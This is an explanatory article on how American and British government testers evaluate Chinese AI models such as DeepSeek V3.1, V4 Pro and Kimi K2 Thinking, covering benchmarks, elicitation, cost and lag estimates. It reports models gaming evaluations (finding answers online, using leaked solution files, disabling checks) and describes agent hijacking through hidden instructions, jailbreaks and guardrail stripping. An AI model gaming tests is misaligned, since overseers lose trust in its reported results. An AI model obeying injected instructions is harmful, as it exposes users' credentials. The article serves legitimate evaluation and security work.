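# How governments assess foreign AI models by testing them

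## What governments want to know about foreign AI models, and what testing can show

Governments assess foreign AI models mainly by running them on sets of tasks and comparing their scores with those of models built at home. An AI model is a program that produces text, computer code or other output, and its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers a developer sets during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private, and outsiders can use these closed models only through the developer's own service or companies licensed to host them. Most of the Chinese models that American and British government testers have written about since 2025 are open-weight, so the testers could run them on their own machines without asking anyone in China.

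### The testers and their task

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it recently took a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was also once called the AI Safety Institute. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the end of 2024 the two had begun to test unreleased models from three leading companies.

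Those companies were cooperating, but in 2025 CAISI was also told to examine rivals' models. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, gave it the job of leading assessments of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", of how widely people adopt foreign systems, and of the state of international competition in AI. Seven weeks later the White House included the same job in America's AI Action Plan, which a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). The plan directs CAISI to study the most capable Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI must also assess what adversaries' systems can do and look for security weaknesses in them, including backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular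 input sets off). NIST cited this mandate in September 2025, when it announced an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

Zelikow and his co-authors argued for giving a government this capacity in December 2024, before either document appeared, in an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. They separate two jobs: checking whether a company's product is safe, and finding out what an enemy could do with AI. Companies already do some of the checking, although Zelikow and his co-authors do not think they should judge their own products. Companies lack the classified threat information needed to study enemies, and have no commercial reason to do so. A hostile state could also train a model of its own design on data that no company has, such as military records or sensor readings, and testing commercial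 products would not reveal it. Zelikow and his co-authors therefore want governments to build and test dangerous models themselves, under heavy security, partly so that intelligence agencies learn which outward signs of such work to watch for.

The essay concedes that public institutions have no prospect of matching the money, staff and know-how of private companies, and predicts that companies will do most of the work alongside government. It argues that the institutes should at least be able to judge the quality of private testing and reach their own conclusions. This argument is stronger for some tasks than others. A private laboratory can download an open-weight Chinese model and score it about as well as CAISI can, but it cannot compare the result with secret intelligence on what a foreign army is trying to do.

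### Four different questions

Officials who commission these tests have four questions in mind, and discussion of the results often runs them together:

- What can this particular model do?
- What could the state behind it do with the model?
- What does that state intend to do?
- What better models does it hold that nobody outside has seen?

A test directly measures only what the model can do. To judge a state's capability from a score, assessors also need to know how many chips the state can spare to run the model, what data it can feed in, whether it has people who know how to use the output, and whether its ministries and armed forces have adopted the model. Open weights make this judgment harder. If a Chinese open-weight model can find flaws in software, every other government and every criminal who downloads it can use it to do the same, so any special advantage for Beijing has to come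 from something other than the model.

The Action Plan calls for assessing adoption as well as capability. CAISI is to assess the adoption of foreign AI systems in general. The Defense Department, working with the Director of National Intelligence, is to compare the adoption of AI tools by the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries. Vivek Chilukuri, a commentator at CNAS, thought the country lacked the means to do this well, because intelligence agencies study foreign countries while the Commerce Department studies the United States, and their analyses are rarely combined.

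Intentions are even harder to measure with a test. Skill at finding flaws in a program is useful both for repairing it and for breaking into it. Political censorship or bias in a model's answers is also weak evidence of a plan, because a model's ideological leanings often emerge from its training data without any deliberate choice by the developer, as Caleb Withers, another of the CNAS commentators, points out.

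Testing a released model shows the minimum its developer can do, but the developer may have a better model it hasn't published. The Action Plan includes two ways to learn about what unpublished models might do. One is to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects ("frontier" models are the most capable in existence at a given time). The other is to study American models as a "preview" of what adversaries will soon possess. The preview works only if the United States is ahead and its rivals are developing AI in much the same way, and Zelikow and his co-authors worry about hostile states whose methods are quite unlike those of Western companies.

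### How an evaluation runs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a Chinese open-weight model can find security flaws in software. The first step is to write down that aim and define it precisely enough to show later what the result covers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also starts with this step. The guide comes from the government testing bodies of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain.

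Next the tester obtains the model and serves it. For an open-weight model, this means downloading the weights, loading them onto a set of specialised chips, and connecting software that passes prompts in and answers out. This setup is easy to get wrong. Operators often quantise a model, which means storing each weight less precisely to save memory, and this can make the model less capable. An error in the template that marks where a user's message starts and stops can also reduce performance. Either fault lowers the average score, but the tester can't identify the fault from that score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science regards this as a particular risk for evaluators who host models themselves, and advises them to try a few tasks first and compare the results with the developer's published scores. This is slightly awkward, because an independent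 tester has to rely on the developer's claims to check its own setup.

The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare models. A benchmark stops being useful once all the good models score near the top. It also misleads if the model's training data contained the tasks or their answers, because the model can then score well by recall. This problem, called contamination, is hard to rule out in a foreign model because a developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data. The usual defence is a held-out benchmark, which testers keep from the public. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI used some held-out benchmarks that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST has since started a wider programme of tests on data that developers cannot see in advance, starting with models that handle images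 as well as text, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The next step, elicitation, takes the most judgement. It means getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, a larger computing budget or further training. To find flaws in a program, for example, a model needs at least a way to read files and run code. Testers provide this with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps. They also decide how long the model may work, because more reasoning generally raises scores but always costs more money.

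A tester who keeps changing the prompt until the score goes up may end up with a prompt that works only on those tasks. The Network's remedy is to divide the tasks into three groups that do not overlap. Evaluators study two to five tasks by hand, use about 70 to 80 per cent to tune the set-up, and leave the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unused until the final run. They report only the score from that run. In the Network's experience, failing to keep these groups separate is among the most common and most damaging mistakes in elicitation.

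Scoring may be simple, as when a program checks whether an attack on a practice target worked. For open-ended answers testers often use a second model as judge, with a written marking scheme, and compare a sample of its marks with human ones. They also choose how many attempts to allow, which matters more than it may seem. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

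1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it scores 10 per cent when allowed one attempt and about 65 per cent when allowed ten, with one success enough to pass. Both figures are correct, but a reader who does not know which one a report uses could misjudge the model's ability.

Last, the tester runs the same tasks on reference models whose abilities are already known. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. All the models must be marked the same way. Whether they should also get the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The Network advises evaluators who want to know what a model is capable of to find the conditions that suit it. A team that has spent years working with American models will probably know better how to get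 good work out of them, so part of the measured gap between American and foreign models may come from the testers' greater familiarity with the American ones.

### What a tester can do with different kinds of access

A government that has only the developer's published claims can do no more than read and compare them. Such claims still matter in policy. In 2024, Zelikow and his co-authors warned that the world's best open-weight model might now be Chinese. They relied on a paper by Tencent, the Chinese company that built the model.

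A public service lets testers put their own questions to the model, but the developer or host controls nearly everything else. The host may quantise the model, shorten the length of text it can handle, or change the configuration from one week to the next. It may also run safeguards, which refuse or block harmful requests, and testers can then mistake a refusal to write attack code for an inability to write it. The host also receives every prompt, so a government that sends a held-out benchmark to a foreign company's servers may be giving the tasks to the people it was keeping them from.

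Testing downloaded weights avoids most of these difficulties. The tester has a fixed copy, can repeat a run a year later, and can keep the test tasks in-house. The download includes any refusals the developer trained into the model, but not the filters a company places around its own service. The tester must also pay for the chips and is responsible for any errors in how the model is run.

Testers have the fullest access when they have a model's weights and can train it further, which lets them remove its refusals or improve it at a particular kind of task. Zelikow and his co-authors consider it obvious that bad actors will strip the guardrails from models with published weights and train them on malicious data. A tester who examines only the model as downloaded may therefore underestimate what an attacker will have. Some companies also let customers train closed models through their services,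 though the company can in principle watch what they do. Even a tester with the weights and a large budget has only its own data to train on, so it can only infer what a foreign army could do with the same model after training it on that army's records.

### Why success and failure count differently

If a model finds the flaw and writes working code to exploit it even once, that shows it can do so, at least with those tools, that budget and that target. Testers do have to establish that the success was genuine. Some models have looked up the answers online, found a solution file left in the test environment, or switched off the check they were supposed to pass, so the Network tells evaluators to read the transcripts as well as the scores. Genuine successes can also be rare, and a model that succeeds one time in twenty is close to useless to a company buying software. In their *Comment on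 NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University pressed NIST on the reliability of AI systems that act over many steps.

A low success rate may be enough for an attacker. If a model solves a task in 5 per cent of independent attempts, a test of ten attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of recording no successes. An attacker who can try a hundred times, and loses nothing by failing, has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

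A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers handled a strong model poorly, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Bad luck is the easiest cause of a low score to deal with, since more attempts will reduce its effect. But a model may also fail because the prompt was confusing, the scaffold lacked a tool, the budget ran out, the model refused, or someone served it badly. Repeating the test under the same conditions does not fix these problems.

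When a model fails a test, the strength of the evidence that it lacks the ability depends on how hard the testers tried to draw that ability out. A score of zero is fairly good evidence if they spent a week improving the prompts, gave the model a generous budget, trained it further to remove refusals, and have transcripts that show it misunderstanding the problem. A single failed run through a public service provides hardly any. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of CAISI's draft guide, says that automated benchmark tests cannot meet every aim of an evaluation and may be most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Those organisations are also the least able to do the extra work that would make a failure informative.

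## DeepSeek, September 2025: a US government report on Chinese models

The Chinese company DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight model that performed well and had reportedly cost little to train. On 30 September CAISI published an evaluation of R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and a newer model, V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) that no government agency had compared DeepSeek with American frontier models so thoroughly before.

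NIST announced that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Of these, performance is the best evidence of what a Chinese company can build. Cost and security matter mostly to potential users. A country can export software that is risky to use and still be a strong rival.

### Running downloaded copies

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them itself instead of sending prompts to DeepSeek's service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This kept its private test tasks off Chinese servers. It also bypassed any company filter on the service, so the political slant CAISI recorded must come from the weights.

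The drawback is that the tests don't cover DeepSeek's app. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* alleges that the app sends users' data to China, which a test of downloaded weights can't confirm or refute. Hartford, the evaluation's sharpest critic, also points out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that prompts typed into the app go to servers in China, while prompts given to a local copy stay on the user's machine. Hartford accuses NIST of deliberately blurring this distinction by counting downloads while warning about national security. The charge is weak because the risks NIST named, poor resistance to attack and censored answers, are both present in the downloaded weights.

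In 2025, CAISI's software engineering results tended to be lower than the developers' own, according to *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, an unsigned trade report from Daily Security Review. The trade report's explanations include differences in tools, computing budgets and the software that ran the agents. When CAISI tested a later DeepSeek model in May 2026, it reproduced one of the developer's published scores to rule out errors in its own hosting.

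### Capability

Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. NIST announced that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them, and that in software engineering and cyber tasks it solved "over 20% more tasks". Readers could take this to mean 20 percentage points or a fifth more tasks. The scores that CAISI published in December 2025, alongside those of a newer Chinese model called Kimi K2 Thinking, show that it means at least a fifth more. They give the percentage of tasks that each model solved:

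| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
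| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Opus 4 solved about 22 per cent more of these tasks than V3.1, a gap of 12 percentage points. The American lead in cyber tasks is much larger than the phrase "over 20%" suggests. In Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, GPT-5 solved 84 per cent more tasks than V3.1. In CVE-Bench, where the model must write a working attack on a known software flaw, Opus 4 solved 82 per cent more.

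But the "best US model" varies from row to row. GPT-5 alone led V3.1 by 15 per cent in software engineering, and V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 in science and in both sets of mathematics problems. V3.1 also scored higher than gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks. Someone choosing a model to download and run could reasonably have concluded from these figures that V3.1 was better, except for cyber work.

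The cyber benchmarks are small. When CAISI searched its test logs for cheating in November 2025, its version of Cybench had 40 tasks and its version of CVE-Bench had 15. It found three cases where GPT-5 solved a Cybench puzzle by finding the answer online, and some where Opus 4 passed a CVE-Bench task through a loophole. It found no successful cheating of either kind by a DeepSeek model. Even if GPT-5 lost credit for three whole tasks, its Cybench score would fall by 7.5 points and still be 26 points ahead of V3.1's, so this kind of cheating explains little of that gap.

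Elicitation may explain more of the gap. The differences are widest on tasks that require a model to use tools over many steps, where results depend heavily on the scaffold and the budget. On knowledge questions, where the set-up matters less, V3.1 came within about a point of the best American model on one benchmark and within six points on the other. Either weakness at long tasks or a scaffold that suited American models better could produce this pattern, and both probably contributed to some degree.

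These scores are the only part of the evaluation that bears directly on a rival's strength. They set a minimum for it, because by September 2025 a Chinese company had built, and was willing to give away, a model that solved two-fifths of a set of hacking puzzles.

### Cost

DeepSeek's appeal rested partly on low prices, so its result on cost surprised people. NIST reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. That model was GPT-5-mini. CAISI compared the cost of finishing a task, which depends on how much text the model reads and writes as well as on the price of each piece:

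cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs more tokens or repeated attempts, and Ticong reports that retries and extra passes offset much of DeepSeek's price advantage. If GPT-5-mini costs 35 per cent less than V3.1, then V3.1 costs about 54 per cent more than GPT-5-mini. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* mistakenly gives this as 35 per cent more.

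Hartford's complaints that CAISI compared costs per token and gave no method both seem to be wrong. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI said it paired V3.1 with a smaller American model to match their performance, and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. A fairer objection is that NIST claims in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models" but bases this on only one such model. Buyers who pay GPT-5-mini's price also don't get GPT-5's scores.

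The cost comparison can help a company choose a supplier, but it is weak evidence about China's resources. Companies set prices for commercial reasons, and a ministry running V3.1 on its own machines would pay for chips and electricity instead.

### Hijacking and jailbreaking

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools such as an email account or a web browser. CAISI explains that in agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of doing its user's task. For example, an agent asked to summarise a mailbox might open a message containing an instruction to forward the user's passwords.

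CAISI had earlier experimented with such attacks using AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates offices, travel agencies, chat channels and banks, with tools for an agent to use in each. In the DeepSeek evaluation, which also used a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions.

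Percentages are more informative than ratios here, because a ratio can look dramatic when the lower rate is close to zero. Ticong reports that R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for American models. In another set of tests, according to Daily Security Review, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model wrote none. Differences this large matter to anyone considering giving a DeepSeek agent access to a mailbox. A Chinese ministry that used the same agent would be exposed to the same attacks, and the differences don't make China more dangerous.

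In jailbreaking, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get help the model would normally refuse. CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to send the models openly malicious requests. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

The 8 per cent figure applies to that technique and isn't a general limit. Several groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 after its release in August 2025, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Academic testers often try a wider range of attacks. Wu, Li and Ni (2025) used seven on DeepSeek's models, with 510 kinds of harmful behaviour. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) called R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed", and said the same of the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and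 Google then let customers retrain.

The jailbreaking result is therefore most relevant to casual misuse and to the risk for a business that offers a DeepSeek chatbot to the public. A state that has the weights does not need a jailbreak. If anything, weak refusals make it easier for anyone to use whatever skill the model has.

Hartford attributes the result to DeepSeek's smaller spending on safety training, and argues that CAISI would have found similar weaknesses in other open models, such as Meta's Llama or France's Mistral. CAISI did test one other open model, gpt-oss, although Hartford says it tested none, but one model is a small sample. A later comparison by the cloud vendor Ubicloud is evidence against his broader argument. DeepSeek's model was the outlier, while the open-weight models Kimi and Nemotron refused nearly all harmful requests in a standard test. Kimi is also Chinese, so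 the weakness seems to be particular to DeepSeek rather than shared by all Chinese or all open-weight models.

### Political answers

CAISI asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and looked for inaccurate or misleading claims that matched the Communist Party's position. DeepSeek's models made four times as many such claims as the American models did. The rates are fairly low. Ticong gives 5 per cent for V3.1 in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

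Other testers have found a similar slant. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the security company Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek in January 2025 and concluded that party policy shaped even the open model. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* describes answers about Estonia that were fairly neutral on events of 1991 and 2007 but more evasive and ideological on events closer to the present. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Its English and Ukrainian answers were mostly accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. Seven questions are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that testing only in English can miss the problem.

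DeepSeek's slant may be partly deliberate, because since 2023 the Chinese government has required developers to teach their models "core socialist values". The slant is therefore some evidence of Beijing's control over Chinese AI companies, and a reason for people abroad to be careful about what they ask DeepSeek, but it doesn't show how capable the models are. Hartford objects that CAISI ran no comparable test of American models for American bias, and he is right that without one the results can't show whose models are more biased overall.

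### Adoption

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, when R1 appeared. V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many models. Ticong reports that this was about 25 per cent more than the American open-weight model used for comparison handled in its first month. These figures seem at odds with NIST's claim that DeepSeek lags in adoption.

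Other counts favour the American side. Based on the download figures in CAISI's December evaluation, gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month on Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, as R1 had in its first month. Neither measure shows how many people use a model, since one download may serve a million people or never be used.

Wider adoption exposes more people to the models' weaknesses in security and political answers, so adoption belongs with the risks to users. It could also give China commercial influence abroad. Downloads from an international website can't show whether Chinese officials and soldiers use the models.

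### Measurement and advocacy

Hartford calls the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". He makes models without refusals and opposes restrictions on open models, so he has a stake in the argument. But the government's presentation of the results gave him grounds for criticism. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His own testers at CAISI were far more careful. As MeriTalk noted, CAISI wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model", and that its measurements had known "methodological limitations".

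Lutnick also used the label "adversary AI", which was already in CAISI's instructions. The label describes the relationship between two governments, and the tests neither support nor undermine it. Hartford points out that CAISI presented no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights. CAISI's tests may not have been able to find a backdoor, but a reader who took "adversary AI" to mean sabotaged software would have been misled.

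CAISI also has a reason to favour the American side. It says its duties include representing American interests abroad and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, so it might well choose comparisons that flatter American companies. Its choice of reference models does lean that way. The headline performance comparison uses whichever American model scored highest, and the headline cost comparison uses a cheap one. Each choice is defensible, and CAISI named the models, so readers can make other comparisons.

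Sceptics with enough chips could rerun some of CAISI's tests, because SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are public, and so are the weights of V3.1 and gpt-oss. Outsiders have to trust CAISI's account of its private benchmarks. Hartford regards this secrecy as proof of advocacy, but it is also the standard way to keep test questions out of training data. CAISI's later conduct counts somewhat in its favour, since it published the scores on which Chinese models beat American ones and the cases in which American models had cheated. There is a much stronger case that the announcement was politically biased than that the test results were.

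Politicians mostly took up the announcement. Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and a consultant who likened the models to "Huawei on steroids". In June 2026, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office still cited CAISI's work on DeepSeek as a way for businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The hijacking results partly support that advice for businesses that want to run agents. They give less support to the comparison with Huawei, a maker of telecommunications equipment, because a model running on a company's own servers needs no connection to its developer.

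### Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025

CAISI's next evaluation was shorter and much calmer in tone. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. It scored below GPT-5 and Opus 4, both already several months old, on software and cyber tasks that require an agent.

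CAISI called Kimi only a "modest improvement" on V3.1. That is fair for most of the scores, and the two models tied on Cybench. On CVE-Bench, however, Kimi solved 38 per cent more tasks than V3.1, a larger relative gap than the software engineering one NIST had emphasised in September. CVE-Bench has about 15 tasks, so the difference may be only two tasks. "Modest" may therefore well be the right word, and the September announcement should have been as cautious.

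Kimi's political answers varied sharply with language. In Chinese it agreed with about 26 per cent of the party talking points CAISI checked for, roughly the same as R1-0528. It agreed with 7 per cent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

A month after release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point. Kimi was the better model, so popularity is a poor guide to which Chinese developer is ahead.

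CAISI concluded more broadly that China's AI industry was gaining depth, with more companies building models at the Chinese frontier and at the worldwide frontier for open-weight models. Kimi beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks, which supports the claim about open-weight models. One new company is limited evidence of a trend, but it means that a setback at DeepSeek, or a ban on its products, would not remove China from the field. It is harder to judge how much the extra developers add to China's capability, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and research papers, and a second strong Chinese company may owe part of its success to them.

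## DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026: turning test scores into a lag in months

By the spring of 2026 CAISI had begun to sum up its results in a single figure. On 1 May it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released the previous month, and said the model lagged behind the frontier, meaning the most capable publicly released American models, "by about 8 months". CAISI also rated V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

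CAISI estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solved and failed, then looks up when American models had reached the same level. The resulting lag in months is easier to understand than a score on a hacking benchmark, and officials can repeat it without explaining anything, but it is further from what the testers observed.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

CAISI compared the models using item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. CAISI's comparison covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, but not every model was tested on every benchmark, and V4 Pro was tested on nine. A plain average of scores would make a model tested mostly on easy benchmarks look better than it was.

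CAISI uses the simplest version. Each model *i* has one number for its ability, θᵢ, and each task *j* has one number for its difficulty, δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half, and that chance rises towards 1 the further its ability exceeds the difficulty. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. A task counts as hard if strong models fail it, and a model counts as strong if it solves hard tasks.

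The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so the ratio is the same for every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds and a 200-point lead means about three times.

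V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Suppose V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, which gives it odds of 1. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead, so its odds are 10^(199/400), or about 3.1, and its chance of success is 3.1/4.1, or 76 per cent. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead. Its odds are about 14, and its chance is 93 per cent. The same calculation for easier and harder tasks gives:

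| V4 Pro's chance | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% | 51 percentage points |
| 50% | 76% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 9 |
| 97% | 99% | 99.8% | 3 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead in every row, but its lead in percentage points falls from 51 to 3 as the tasks get easier. Much of the disagreement about how far behind China is comes from the fact that the same gap in points can produce very different gaps in percentages.

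### From ability to months

CAISI plots the leading models' scores against their release dates and fits one straight line to the American models and another to the Chinese. V4 Pro's lag is the time from the date when the American line reaches its score to its release, which is about eight months. CAISI also found that V4 Pro performed at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, so comparing the two models' release dates gives the same lag without a fitted line.

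Estimating the lag from a trend line has advantages over looking for a matching model. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models appear every few weeks or months and seldom have equal scores. A line also treats both countries alike, but it can hide a sudden change of pace. On a straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a score of 999 corresponds to about the end of November 2025, but the matching model, Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026. A Chinese model that scored 999 in April would therefore have been about five months behind based on the line, and less than three months behind based on the release date of Opus 4.6. The line may be more accurate, since another American model could have been stronger than Opus 4.6 at the time.

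Either way, the lag measures how long ago American models performed as well as Chinese models do now. Estimating when Chinese models will reach today's American level requires a forecast, which can give quite a different gap. In July 2026 the commentator scaling01 put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about five months behind on one index. But scaling01 also projected that the Chinese trend on that index would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced that model in April 2026.

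CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of ±28 points, with 95 per cent confidence. To turn this into time, take GPT-5's score as roughly 800. American models then climbed from 800 to 1260 in about eight months:

(1260 − 800) / 8 ≈ 57 points per month

28 / 57 ≈ 0.5 months

So the stated uncertainty amounts to about two weeks. It reflects the limited number of tasks tested, and assumes that the formula and the choice of benchmarks are right. Similarly, an opinion poll's margin of error covers chance variation in who answered, but not the effect of a badly worded question.

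### DeepSeek's benchmarks and CAISI's

DeepSeek's own published results show a shorter lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The lag is therefore about two months on one set of benchmarks and eight on the other, and this six-month difference is twelve times the stated uncertainty of half a month.

CAISI's full set gives these percentages of tasks solved:

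| Domain and benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software: PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Science: FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
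| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

Nearly all of V4 Pro's deficit comes from three of the nine benchmarks. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI used a version that only a few outsiders may have seen. CTF-Archive-Diamond is CAISI's selection of 285 hard hacking challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. On these three, V4 Pro averages 41 per cent, Opus 4.6 averages 56 and GPT-5.5 averages 76. On the other six, V4 Pro averages 88 per cent, Opus 4.6 averages 87 and GPT-5.5 averages 92, so V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek claimed.

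So DeepSeek's figures may well be accurate, and its choice of benchmarks may explain most of the disagreement. Other developers choose benchmarks in the same way. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 counted 24 that tested vision or work as an agent and none that tested cyber skills. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' own figures were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

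To guard against selective reporting, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop tests on which a Chinese model did well. This doesn't make the benchmarks a fair sample of what AI can do, because someone still had to choose which skills to include. CAISI was also selective in its chart contrasting the two sets of benchmarks. The chart includes only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails, although the model's score of 800 also counts the mathematics benchmarks.

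Contamination of the public tests could explain why V4 Pro does so much worse on the three hard benchmarks, and would fit its poor results on both held-out ones. But even without contamination, public tests on which every model scores above 90 per cent can hide a real difference. V4 Pro may simply be weaker at long tasks with tools and at unfamiliar puzzles. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, told a state newspaper that Chinese models are comparable in basic capabilities but have weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

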